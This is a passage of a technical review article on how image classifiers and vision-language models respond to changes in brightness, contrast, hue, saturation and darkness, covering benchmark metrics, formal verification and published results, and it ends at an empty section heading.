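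ImageNet-C doesn't include darkening, increased contrast or hue shifts, so a good score on its brightness test isn't evidence that a network can classify dark images correctly. The same severity level can also differ in strength between datasets. At severity 3, the code uses a contrast factor of 0.2 for ImageNet images but 0.4 for the tiny images in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

### Corruption error

To reduce five error rates to one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a network with AlexNet. Write E(s) for the network's error rate at severity s and A(s) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

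CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)],

usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to put hard and easy corruptions on a similar footing before averaging the 15 scores into a mean corruption error.

The invented baseline above, used here in place of AlexNet, has errors that sum to 300. Network A's errors sum to 220, which gives a corruption error of 73. Network B's sum to 225, which gives 75. The two scores are almost equal, although the networks behave very differently.

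The relative corruption error separates them. It subtracts each network's clean error first, so that it compares how much each network loses:

relative CE = [sum of E(s) − 5 × clean error] / [sum of A(s) − 5 × AlexNet's clean error].

Network A scores (220 − 100)/(300 − 200) = 120%, and network B scores (225 − 180)/100 = 45%. Network A is more accurate than the baseline at every level but loses more accuracy on average.

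The relative score shouldn't be used alone. A classifier that calls every picture "dog" scores a perfect zero.

ResNet-50 has published corruption errors of 57 for brightness and 71 for contrast. These scores are percentages of AlexNet's average error on the same corruption, not error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich also give AlexNet's average error on each corruption, so readers can convert the scores to error rates.

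| | Clean error | Brightness, average of five levels | Contrast, average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.5% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | about 32% | about 61% |
| ResNet-50's corruption error | | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-50's relative corruption error | | 62 | 89 |

Converting the scores gives ResNet-50 an error rate of 0.57 × 56.5 = 32.2% for brightness and 0.71 × 85.3 = 60.6% for contrast. These error rates differ by 28 points, while the scores, 57 and 71, differ by only 14. Compared with its error on unaltered pictures, ResNet-50's error rises by about 8 points for brightness and 37 for contrast.

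Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, because ResNet-50's relative score, averaged over all 15 corruptions, was 105, against 100 for AlexNet. That conclusion doesn't hold for brightness, where ResNet-50 lost well under two-thirds as much accuracy as AlexNet. Most of the 15 corruptions are noise, blur and other damage, so the average is a poor summary of how a network handles light and colour.

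VGG-11, another network of the period, has a contrast score of 86 and a relative score of 102. It was therefore more accurate than AlexNet on low-contrast pictures, but it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when contrast was reduced. The contrast score is more useful to someone who needs correct answers in fog, and the relative score to a researcher asking whether the newer design copes better with low contrast or was simply better at everything.

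### Flip probability

A classifier may be accurate on a video feed and still change its prediction from one frame to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. They generated a sequence of more than 30 frames from each validation image, with each frame slightly different from the one before. The benchmark has ten kinds of sequence, and brightness is the only one of the four photometric changes it includes.

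The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of times the label differs from the label of the previous frame) / [m × (n − 1)].

Suppose a classifier labels the five frames of one sequence dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog, and labels all five frames of another sequence cat. The label changes in two of the eight comparisons between consecutive frames, so the flip probability is 25%. For noise sequences, every frame is instead compared with the clean picture. Dividing the flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate.

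AlexNet changes its label at 4.89% of the steps in the brightness sequences. ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 62, meaning that its flip probability is 62% of AlexNet's, or about 3.0%. Over 30 steps, this averages about 0.9 label changes per picture. Most of these changes may occur in a minority of pictures where two classes have nearly equal scores.

Flip probability differs slightly from prediction agreement, which compares each altered picture with the original. In the first sequence above, the label flips twice and returns to its starting value, so the first and last frames agree. A classifier that switched once from dog to wolf and stayed there would have fewer flips but end with the wrong label. Flip probability is better for measuring flicker in video labels, while agreement is better for testing whether a strong change eventually alters the label.

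### When the measures disagree

VGG-11 and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, have nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures. Their published brightness scores give different winners.

| Brightness | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 31.0% | 30.2% | ResNet-18 |
| Corruption error | 75 | 69 | ResNet-18 |
| Relative corruption error | 86 | 67 | ResNet-18 |
| Flip rate | 76 | 78 | VGG-11 |
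| Top-5 distance | 85 | 92 | VGG-11 |

Top-5 distance measures how much the order of a network's five likeliest classes changes between frames, again relative to AlexNet. ResNet-18 keeps more of its accuracy than VGG-11, with error rising by about 9 percentage points against 11. But VGG-11's predictions are slightly steadier from one frame to the next. They flip in about 3.7% of steps, against 3.8% for ResNet-18, which is a tiny difference, but the difference in top-5 distance is more convincing. The two rankings may differ partly because ImageNet-C makes large changes to images and ImageNet-P makes small ones.

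Shen and colleagues avoid that difficulty by measuring accuracy and agreement on the same altered pictures. For each measure, they draw a response curve and take the area under it, which is the average over all strengths.

A third approach is to look at the features inside the network, the long lists of numbers from which it computes its class scores. If a and b are the features of a picture before and after a change, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists:

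cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| × |b|).

Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the lists of features a network computes for the original and changed images. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It can detect movement before any label changes, and some training methods reward it directly, but it is a poor substitute for prediction agreement. Suppose two tiny networks each have two features and choose the class with the larger one. In the first network, a brightness change moves the features from (10, 9) to (9, 10), so the similarity is 0.99 but the label changes. In the second, the features move from (10, 1) to (10, 6), so the similarity is only 0.90 but the label stays the same. The first network is therefore more stable by feature similarity but less stable by prediction agreement.

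*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers that first score a picture on a list of concepts and then choose a class from those scores. All three start from the same CLIP features, so their feature similarity is identical. On ImageNet it averaged 0.72 at the highest severity, while the classifiers' accuracies fell from 70%, 75% and 72% to 27%, 35% and 32%. The changes were noise, blur, fog and simulated sensor faults, so these figures don't apply to brightness or hue. For those changes too, a similarity of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the features of two unrelated photographs are, since a network that gave every picture the same features would score a perfect 1.

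### Severity 3 is not one amount of damage

A severity level doesn't mean the same thing for every change, although people often describe a network as robust "at severity 3" as if it did. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet got 56.5% of pictures wrong on brightness, 65.8% on saturation and 85.3% on contrast. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust the features inside vision models, CLIP's accuracy visibly fell from severity 3 for one kind of noise but only from severity 4 for another. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object.

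One remedy is to choose the levels by how much they alter the picture. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares the original and altered pictures pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 20 × log10(255 / e),

where e is the typical size of the pixel error (the square root of the mean squared error). The unit is the decibel. A higher PSNR means a closer copy, and halving the error adds about 6 dB. Zhang and colleagues computed PSNR for 500 ImageNet pictures at every level, together with SSIM, a score that compares local patterns of light and dark. They adjusted the strengths of their six sensor faults before testing any network, aiming for about 25 dB at severity 1 and 12 to 14 dB at severity 5.

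Zhang and colleagues kept the published ImageNet-C levels for the four natural corruptions, and these levels differ widely in how much they change an image. Fog at severity 1, the lightest level, had a PSNR of 14.4 dB, which means a typical pixel value changes by about 49 out of 255. JPEG compression at severity 5, the heaviest level, had a PSNR of 24.7 dB, a change of about 15. They warn that even after calibration, the same severity doesn't mean equal difficulty across corruption types.

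PSNR can also mislead when it is used to compare different photometric changes. Suppose a grey photograph has pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness at ImageNet-C's severity 2 adds 0.2 to every pixel, which gives a PSNR of 14.0 dB if nothing clips. Contrast at severity 5 shrinks the differences between pixels to a twentieth of their original size, so the typical error is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and the PSNR is 14.4 dB. The nearly blank picture therefore has a slightly higher PSNR than the one that is moderately brighter but still clear. Equal PSNR doesn't mean equal difficulty for a person or a network, so PSNR is better for checking the order of levels within one change than for matching levels across different changes.

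Even that basic check is worthwhile. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured published degradations at their nominal levels from 1 to 5. One contrast change scored about 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4, where the picture was nearly destroyed, but 37 dB at level 3 and 31 dB at level 5, where it was close to the original. The most likely explanation is a software fault. One of two saturation changes left the picture untouched at level 1. Plotting accuracy against those level numbers would make mistakes in the scale look like properties of the network.

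Shen and colleagues draw random strengths from the full range of a change instead of using preset levels, and grade each altered picture on their scale of lost visual information. When they placed ImageNet-C's pictures on this scale, divided into 40 equal steps, the five preset strengths covered only a small part of it. Their method counts any picture that scores better than the original as unchanged, so a boost in contrast could alter a network's answers at a recorded strength of zero. The smoothing also forces each curve to fall or stay level, which would hide a real recovery at higher strengths.

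Testers can't use image-quality scores to determine which strengths of change occur in practice. To find this out, *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) compared synthetic changes with 4,000 street photographs that people had labelled for weather, glare and other conditions. The study tested models that rate how streets look, but the calibration also applies to object classifiers. Tan measured statistics such as average saturation and contrast in photographs labelled as foggy, then adjusted a physical model of fog until it produced the same shift in those statistics. Real fog corresponded to a scattering strength of 0.95, so the strongest setting, 2.0, simulated fog about twice as thick.

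Of Tan's 57 levels, 33 corresponded to conditions found in the photographs. For contrast these were factors of 0.8 and 1.25, and for saturation 0.7 and 1.3. Tan fitted only fog and rain directly to labelled pictures, so the contrast and saturation limits are less precise. Even so, ImageNet-C's mildest contrast factor is 0.4, a larger reduction than the strongest Tan tried (0.6). ResNet-50's error of about 61% on contrast therefore mostly measures its performance in conditions rarer than an ordinary dull day.

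Calibration against photographs can also show that a synthetic change goes in the wrong direction. Tan's simulated glare made pictures brighter, but photographs labelled for glare were darker than clear ones, so each stronger setting moved further from real glare. An early version of the rain effect drew streaks that sharpened the picture, whereas real rain softens it, so Tan rebuilt the effect.

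The choice of levels had a large effect on the result. Tan measured 192 combinations of image change and rating, each at the level that shifted the rating most. Only nine of these shifts were larger than the ordinary variation in ratings when the questions were reordered, and all nine came from changes stronger than any found in the photographs.

### The average shift and the worst one

A response curve normally shows average-case sensitivity, the share of pictures a classifier gets right when the change is chosen without regard to the classifier. Worst-case sensitivity is measured with the most harmful change within a permitted range, chosen separately for each picture. Hosseini and Poovendran measured worst-case sensitivity to changes in hue and saturation on CIFAR-10.

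The method is a random search. For each picture, the program picks a random hue rotation from the whole colour wheel, applies it to every pixel and checks whether the classifier's label has changed. If not, it tries again with a new hue rotation and a small saturation shift, whose permitted size grows with every attempt. The program stops when the label changes or after 1,000 attempts. The value channel of HSV stays fixed.

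VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% on the unaltered pictures to 5.7% in the worst case. The average effect was much smaller, as the first attempt, a single random hue rotation, changed the label for only a little over 14% of the pictures.

The gap comes from the number of attempts. If one shift in every hundred makes the network misclassify a particular picture, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include one. If only one in every thousand does, the chance is still 63%. An accuracy of 5.7% therefore means that nearly every picture has at least one harmful recolouring, though most recolourings may still be harmless. More attempts could only lower the figure, so 5.7% is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

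Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the colour changes arise. A person trying to get a banned picture past a filter can keep trying different colours, so the worst case matters. Changes in daylight aren't chosen to cause errors, so the average is usually more informative for a wildlife camera, provided that the tested strengths resemble real conditions. For an aircraft or a medical device, a rare failure may be unacceptable even if nobody is trying to cause it.

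Hosseini and Poovendran chose their colour shifts assuming that people would still recognise the objects, and supported this with sample pictures and research on how people use shape to recognise them. Some of the more extreme recolourings might still have confused people, especially in pictures only 32 pixels wide.

A network trained to withstand the worst possible tiny change to each pixel fell from 87.3% accuracy to 8.4% under the search for worst-case colour changes, so its training gave almost no protection against them. VGG16 trained on randomly recoloured pictures had 89.9% accuracy on normal pictures and 69.1% under the search.

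### Proving a result for a whole range

Testing strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 doesn't show what happens at 0.15, and a random search that finds no failure may have missed one. Formal verification can prove whether a network fails at any strength in a range. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a prototype network from Airbus, which is considering such networks to help pilots on the ground. The prototype classifies small greyscale pictures as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%).

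For each of those 1,145 pictures, Elboher and colleagues defined a continuous set of altered versions. The brightness change adds the same number b, from −β to β, to every pixel. The contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed average by a number c from 1 − γ to 1 + γ. They build the change into the network as an extra first layer with one new input, b or c. A program called Marabou then searches for a value of that input that produces a wrong label. A conclusive answer is either SAT (satisfiable), which means that such a value exists and the program supplies it, or UNSAT, which means that none exists and so proves that the label stays the same over the whole range.

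A proof is possible because of how the network is built. Its units compute weighted sums and then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is made of two straight lines. When only b varies, the class scores are therefore also made of straight pieces. Suppose the score for "aircraft" exceeds its nearest rival by

m(b) = 1 − 40·ReLU(b − 0.12) + 80·ReLU(b − 0.15) − 40·ReLU(b − 0.18).

The lead is 1 at both b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so testing only those two strengths reveals no error. But the lead falls to −0.2 at b = 0.15, and the label is wrong for every b between 0.145 and 0.155. The lead is made of straight pieces, each lowest at one of its ends, so a verifier needs to check only the corners at 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 and the ends of the range. Real networks have far more pieces, and most of the work in verification goes into ruling out large groups of them at once.

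| Permitted change | Brightness: pictures proved safe | Contrast: pictures proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) |
| Up to ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |
| Up to ±0.9 | not tested | 241 of 1,145 (21%) |

The brightness column leaves out 48 pictures whose analysis ran out of time. They may have been harder than the rest, and counting them as unproved lowers the result from 87% to 84%. The brightness and contrast columns also use different units, so the table doesn't show that one change is harder than the other.

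Any wrong label found within ±0.1 also lies within ±0.2, so the share of proved pictures can't rise as the range widens. Tests at single strengths don't have this property. Elboher and colleagues used it to avoid about 60% of the runs. If the network failed at ±0.3, they didn't need to test ±0.4.

The proofs cover only particular pictures and an exact formula, so they don't guarantee that the network will be right about the next aircraft it sees. The brightness formula also has no clipping, so the proofs don't cover an overexposed photograph in which a bright sky has turned solid white. Size is another obstacle, since this network has about 8,000 ReLU units and takes 32 by 32 grey pixels, or 1,024 numbers, while a typical ImageNet classifier takes about 150,000.

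Proving a classifier safe against two changes separately doesn't prove it safe against both together. When Elboher and colleagues let every pixel vary independently by up to 0.05, as noise does, they could prove only 235 of the 1,097 pictures safe. Allowing a brightness change of up to ±0.1 as well reduced that to 194. They couldn't combine contrast with noise, because that would multiply two varying quantities, the contrast and the pixel value, and the verifier handles only products in which one factor is fixed.

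## How sensitive classifiers have been found to be

Most published measurements use photographs from ImageNet and networks designed between 2012 and 2021. The older networks in these tests often change their predictions after a shift in colour or light that most people would disregard. Newer networks do this much less often, though the size of the improvement depends on the type and strength of the shift.

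### Hue and saturation

The most detailed figures on hue come from Mertens and colleagues. They rotated the hues of all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in steps of 10 degrees, which gave 35 altered copies of the set. They also scaled saturation by 41 factors from 0 to 2. They ran every copy through networks trained by others and measured accuracy and prediction agreement.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Same label, hue shift up to 30° | Same label, all hue shifts | Same label, saturation factors between 0.5 and 1.5 | Same label, all saturation factors |
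|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 71.8% | 43.1% | 86.3% | 74.6% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 86.1% | 65.9% | 94.3% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 84.7% | 65.9% | 93.7% | 87.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 91.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% | 95.0% |

The average over all hue shifts mostly reflects strong ones, because only 6 of the 35 are within 30 degrees of the original. Under the other 29, AlexNet's label stayed the same for about 37% of pictures and ResNet-50's for about 78%. AlexNet's performance fell roughly linearly up to a shift of about 80 degrees in either direction, then levelled off.

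Averaged over all hue shifts, 20% of ResNet-50's labels changed, but its accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points, from 80.3% to 71.3%. The published figures imply that, out of every 1,000 pictures, about 115 went from right to wrong, 25 from wrong to right, and 60 from one wrong answer to another. Right answers were more stable than wrong ones. ResNet-50 kept 86% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, and AlexNet kept 53% and 31%.

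When a hue shift changed the label, the new label was often not the network's second choice for the original picture. Mertens and colleagues found that AlexNet had ranked the new label about 58 places below its first choice on average over all hue shifts, and about 11 places below for shifts up to 30 degrees. The spread around these averages is very wide (a standard deviation of 122 places in the first case), so a minority of very low-ranked labels probably raises them.

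Averaged over all saturation factors, the five networks lost only about 4% of their accuracy, compared with about 22% for hue shifts. But that average includes many mild changes. With all colour removed, AlexNet lost 40% of its accuracy and VGG-16 lost 19%, close to their average losses under hue shifts (42% and 23%).

Mertens and colleagues found an average loss of 30.9% over hue shifts for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, close to the 31.6% that Flachot and Gegenfurtner had reported earlier for separately trained copies of the same three designs.

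Their conclusion that larger models are less sensitive is less secure. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and ResNet-18 about 12 million, yet both kept the same label on 65.9% of pictures, so depth or training may matter more than size. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 80.3%, well above the 76.1% in the ImageNet-C tests. PyTorch's library offers two sets of weights for this network, and the higher accuracy suggests that they used the newer set, which was trained for longer with heavier augmentation. That training probably explains some of ResNet-50's stability.

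The same doubt applies to their finding that the training data has little or no effect. They compared networks trained on ImageNet, on Places365, a collection of scenes, and on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. AlexNet kept its label on 43% to 45% of pictures with all three. However, ResNet-50 fell from 80.0% to 63.2% with Stylized ImageNet, and DenseNet-161 fell from 75.9% to 66.2% with Places365. The training recipe may explain part of the ResNet-50 gap, but the data can't be ruled out as a cause.

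A classifier built on top of an older network can inherit its sensitivity. EmoNet is AlexNet with a new final layer that sorts pictures by the emotion they arouse, using 20 labels. It kept the same label for 72.4% of pictures under hue shifts of up to 30 degrees, close to AlexNet's 71.8%. Shifting the hue by a few degrees is unlikely to change how a photograph of a puppy makes people feel, so many of the label changes were probably mistakes. EmoNet did slightly better than AlexNet under strong shifts, perhaps because it has only 20 labels to choose from, compared with AlexNet's 1,000.

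### Colour casts

A colour cast tints everything, including the greys that a hue rotation leaves unchanged. De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), made 15 altered versions of the 49,101 ImageNet validation pictures that have colour. For six of the versions they set one or two of the red, green and blue channels to zero. The table gives the accuracy of three of their networks. EfficientNet-B7 is a large network from 2019, here in a version also trained on unlabelled pictures for which another network supplied the labels. The second column, calculated from the luma formula, shows how dark each cast makes a white pixel.

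| Channels kept | Luma left in a white pixel | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 with extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 56.7% | 78.3% | 86.8% |
| Red and green (yellow cast) | 89% | 23.3% | 67.0% | 83.9% |
| Green and blue (cyan cast) | 70% | 12.8% | 60.6% | 82.7% |
| Green | 59% | 4.6% | 44.4% | 79.1% |
| Red and blue (magenta cast) | 41% | 4.2% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| Red | 30% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 74.9% |
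| Blue | 11% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 63.2% |

Every network lost the most accuracy on the blue version. De and Pedersen report that the networks put most of the blue pictures in underwater classes such as jellyfish, or in classes associated with night scenes. One reason is the colour, since most photographed jellyfish are surrounded by blue water. Another is probably darkness, because a white surface keeps only about a ninth of its luma when reduced to its blue channel. Accuracy in the table falls roughly as luma falls, with green as the main exception, so these tests measure the effect of darkening as well as tint.

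They also set every pixel's hue to zero, which turns all colours red while keeping their saturation and value. The networks then favoured reddish classes such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.6%, about the same as with all saturation removed (67.4%). AlexNet was more accurate on greyscale pictures (32.6%) than on pictures with a yellow cast (23.3%), although the yellow versions still contain two of the three original channels.

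Only one of the 15 versions resembles a change that photographs routinely undergo. De and Pedersen reduced the pictures to the smaller range of colours that newspaper printing can reproduce. This lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 18 points, the ResNet's by about 7 and the large EfficientNet's by about 3. AlexNet's loss was nearly as large as when all colour was removed.

Larger EfficientNets were generally less sensitive. Without the extra pictures, the smallest lost about 10 points of accuracy on greyscale pictures and the largest about 5. The larger versions also take larger input pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more weights. Accuracy didn't improve with every increase in size. On blue-only pictures, it was 54.8% for B5, 36.6% for B6 and 61.6% for B7.

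### Brightness

In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied every channel by a factor between 0.5 and 2.9, in steps of 0.1, and clipped the result at 255. They applied the 24 altered levels to 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 per class. The table shows a selection.

| Brightness factor | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
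| 0.5 | 58.3% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 67.3% | 75.1% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| 1 (unaltered) | 71.6% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 85.8% |
| 1.3 | 68.3% | 74.3% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| 2.9 | 28.5% | 53.0% | 45.4% | 53.9% |

Changing the brightness by 30% in either direction lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. Doubling it lowered accuracy by 14 points, and halving it by 6. Clipping is the most likely reason for the difference. Doubling the brightness clips every channel value above 127, and multiplying it by 2.9 clips every value of 88 or more, while halving only merges neighbouring values. Without human scores at these strengths, it is unclear how much of the loss at the highest brightness levels is due to the classifier's sensitivity and how much to missing information.

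ResNet-50 beat GoogLeNet by 10 points on unaltered pictures and by less than 1 point at a factor of 2.9. GoogLeNet lost the least of the six networks in the study, and AlexNet lost the most.

The clean accuracies in the 2023 experiment are suspiciously high. AlexNet gets 71.6%, compared with 56.6% in the tests by Mertens and colleagues, who used validation pictures. Hu and colleagues probably drew their pictures from the training set, which the networks had already learned from. The losses may still be realistic, because they are close to those on ImageNet-C, which uses validation pictures. ImageNet-C adds 0.1 to 0.5 to the HSV value, which for a mid-grey pixel is the same as multiplying by 1.2 to 2. Averaged over five such factors, ResNet-50 lost about 7 points in the 2023 experiment and about 8 on ImageNet-C, while AlexNet lost about 12 and 13.

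### Larger pretrained encoders

Few current systems use AlexNet or VGG. Many add a small classifier to the features of a large encoder trained on hundreds of millions of images. DINOv2, one such encoder, has a mean corruption error of about 24 on ImageNet-C, and its 2025 successor has about 20.

Those scores average all 15 kinds of damage. The successor has a clean error of 11.6%, and AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 85.3% on contrast, so the successor's lowest plausible scores are 11.6/56.5, or about 21, for brightness and 11.6/85.3, or about 14, for contrast. A mean of 20 is therefore not far above what a perfectly robust network of the same clean accuracy would get. This rules out large losses on most of the 15 corruptions, but not a sizeable loss on one of them, such as contrast. These encoders also took pictures of 448 or 512 pixels a side, where AlexNet takes about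 224, which may account for some of the gain.

AlexNet's large loss of accuracy under hue shifts is therefore a poor guide to how a 2025 encoder performs. But ImageNet-C has no hue test, so its scores don't establish how well such an encoder handles unusual colours.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. If the question comes with a fixed list of possible answers, the model does much the same job as a classifier. Its errors can come from how it processes the language as well as the picture, and some questions can be answered without the picture.

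In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three strengths. They also measured how much their two sets of questions depend on the pictures. On 869 questions sampled from MMBench, average accuracy was 88% with the picture and about 41% without it. On a sample of university-level problems from MMMU-Pro, the picture added only 12 percentage points.

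| Change | Points lost, MMBench | Points lost, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down picture | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Mildest glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |

Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points on average, but by 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL family. Mild and medium changes in brightness made almost no difference. Enlarging the picture with a crude resampling method at the highest strength lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points.

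Colour changes barely affected results on MMMU-Pro, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a model can often answer the questions without the picture. On MMBench, greyscale removed about 7% of what the pictures contributed (3.2 of 46.7 points). Even that may overstate the sensitivity, because some of the questions ask about picture style or the attributes of objects, where colour can be part of the correct answer. The inversion result is harder to dismiss, although a photographic negative changes light and dark as well as colour, and ordinary camera use doesn't produce one.

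In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions whose answers don't depend on colour. They started with 493 pictures and recoloured each in nine ways, shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, in the object the question asked about, or in the largest region unrelated to the question. People removed results that looked unnatural or barely changed. A model scored a point for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions.

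| Model | Pictures with all ten answers right |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV, 0.5 billion weights | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in writing before answering | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion weights | 86.2% |

This scoring is strict. A model that was right on each version 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right for only about 60% of the pictures (0.95^10). The score also mixes accuracy with stability, because a model that gets the original picture wrong scores nothing for it, even if its answers never change. GPT-4o's 46.2% could mean that it often answers wrongly whatever the colours, or that it is usually right but changes its answer after recolouring.

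GPT-4o gained nearly 24 points when it wrote out its reasoning about the same altered images, which suggests that much of its difficulty lay in getting from the picture to an answer. Gemini gained only 3 points. Larger models generally did better, and the four that scored above 80% were all large open models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are several generations old, and Liang and colleagues give no human score for this part of their test, so we can't tell from it how far a current model falls short of people.

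### Darkness and real cameras

A brightness factor of 0.5 looks moderate compared with the darkness of an unlit room. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on about 9,400 multiple-choice questions about indoor scenes at five levels of darkness, with exposure reduced by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. Each stop halves the light.

Pixel values are not proportional to light, so the software converts them before reducing the exposure. It raises each value x (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the power 2.2 to approximate the amount of light, halves the result once per stop, and then raises it to the power 1/2.2. The first level divides the light by four, which multiplies the pixel value by about 0.53, close to the darkest setting in the brightness study by Hu and colleagues. At the fifth level the factor is 0.06, so white becomes about 15 out of 255 and the whole picture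 is reduced to about 16 shades.

Each level of darkness has two versions, one with only the exposure reduced and one that also has simulated sensor noise. Accuracy fell in both, and fell further with noise. At the darkest level, some models scored below GPT-4 when GPT-4 was given only the text of the question. At the two darkest levels, some scores were between 30% and 35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

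The errors at that point show how little the models got from the pictures. Park and colleagues examined one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with 8 billion weights. It answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, though black was correct for 15%. When asked whether an object was in the room, it missed 89% of the objects that were there and rarely reported objects that weren't.

People could not see much either. In a separate test, GPT-4o and people answered open questions about recorded walks through homes.

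| Darkness | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original light | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 4 stops darker, with noise | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| 7.5 stops darker, with noise | 66.8% | 50.7% |

At the darkest setting in the table, GPT-4o did much better than people, who had started 10 points ahead. A program can distinguish pixel values of 5 and 9, while a person looking at a screen may see only black. A fall in a model's accuracy at such dark settings therefore doesn't mean that it does worse than people. Some of GPT-4o's lead may also come from good guesses about what homes usually contain.

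All of these pictures were darkened by software, and real cameras may behave differently. Park and colleagues checked their method against pairs of photographs that an indoor camera had taken of the same scenes in normal and low light. They darkened the normal photograph in software and compared it with the real dark one. Reducing the exposure alone gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.4 dB, and adding simulated noise raised it only to 26.1 dB. A typical pixel was still off by about 13 out of 255, a large error for a dark picture. The noise itself became much more realistic, as a measure of the difference between its distribution and that of real noise fell from 14.8 to 3.3.

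Reducing brightness alone therefore leaves out the effects of darkness on a photograph that made the models' answers worse. Tests that only multiply pixel values probably overstate how well models handle dark rooms. However, the check compared the pictures, not the models' accuracy on them. To show that the simulation predicts accuracy, the models would have to answer the same questions about the real dark photographs. A ranking of models on synthetic darkness also may not hold for a particular camera, because the camera's software adjusts exposure, colour balance and noise as well.

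### Which change costs the most

The tests used different pictures and formulas, and probably different weights for ResNet-50. They are still similar enough to roughly compare the two networks that appear in most of them.

| Change | Points lost by AlexNet | Points lost by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, factors between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Saturation, all factors from 0 to 2 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
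| Brightness, factor 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Brightness, factor 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Hue, up to 30° | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Hue, all shifts | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| Brightness, factor 2 | 23.0 | 14.1 |
| Contrast, ImageNet-C's five factors from 0.4 to 0.05 | 41.8 | about 37 |

Contrast changes lowered accuracy the most, but at strengths well beyond the range Tan found in street photographs. Only contrast changes hurt ResNet-50 nearly as much as AlexNet. A hue shift of up to 30 degrees and a 30% change in brightness each lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2 points. Strong hue shifts and doubled brightness both badly hurt AlexNet, while doubled brightness hurt ResNet-50 more than strong hue shifts did. Saturation changes had the least effect until nearly all the colour was gone.

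Removing colour lowered the scores of the open vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 by about 3 points, and strong darkening lowered them by 1 to 4 points. These drops were smaller than those from blurring or flipping the image. Extreme darkness with sensor noise is the main exception.

Hue shifts of up to 30 degrees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.1 points but changed its label on 9% of the pictures. This may hardly matter for a program that counts species in a year of photographs, because many of the changes replace one wrong label with another. But it is a serious fault in a program that tracks a single animal from frame to frame.

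## Why classifiers change their answers

Because a network's calculations include constants, uniformly darkening an image can change which class scores highest. Training also makes networks sensitive to such edits, because they learn to use colour wherever it predicts the label, and few of their training photographs are very dark, low in contrast or oddly coloured. A strong enough edit also removes the detail that distinguishes one class from another.

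### Constants in the arithmetic

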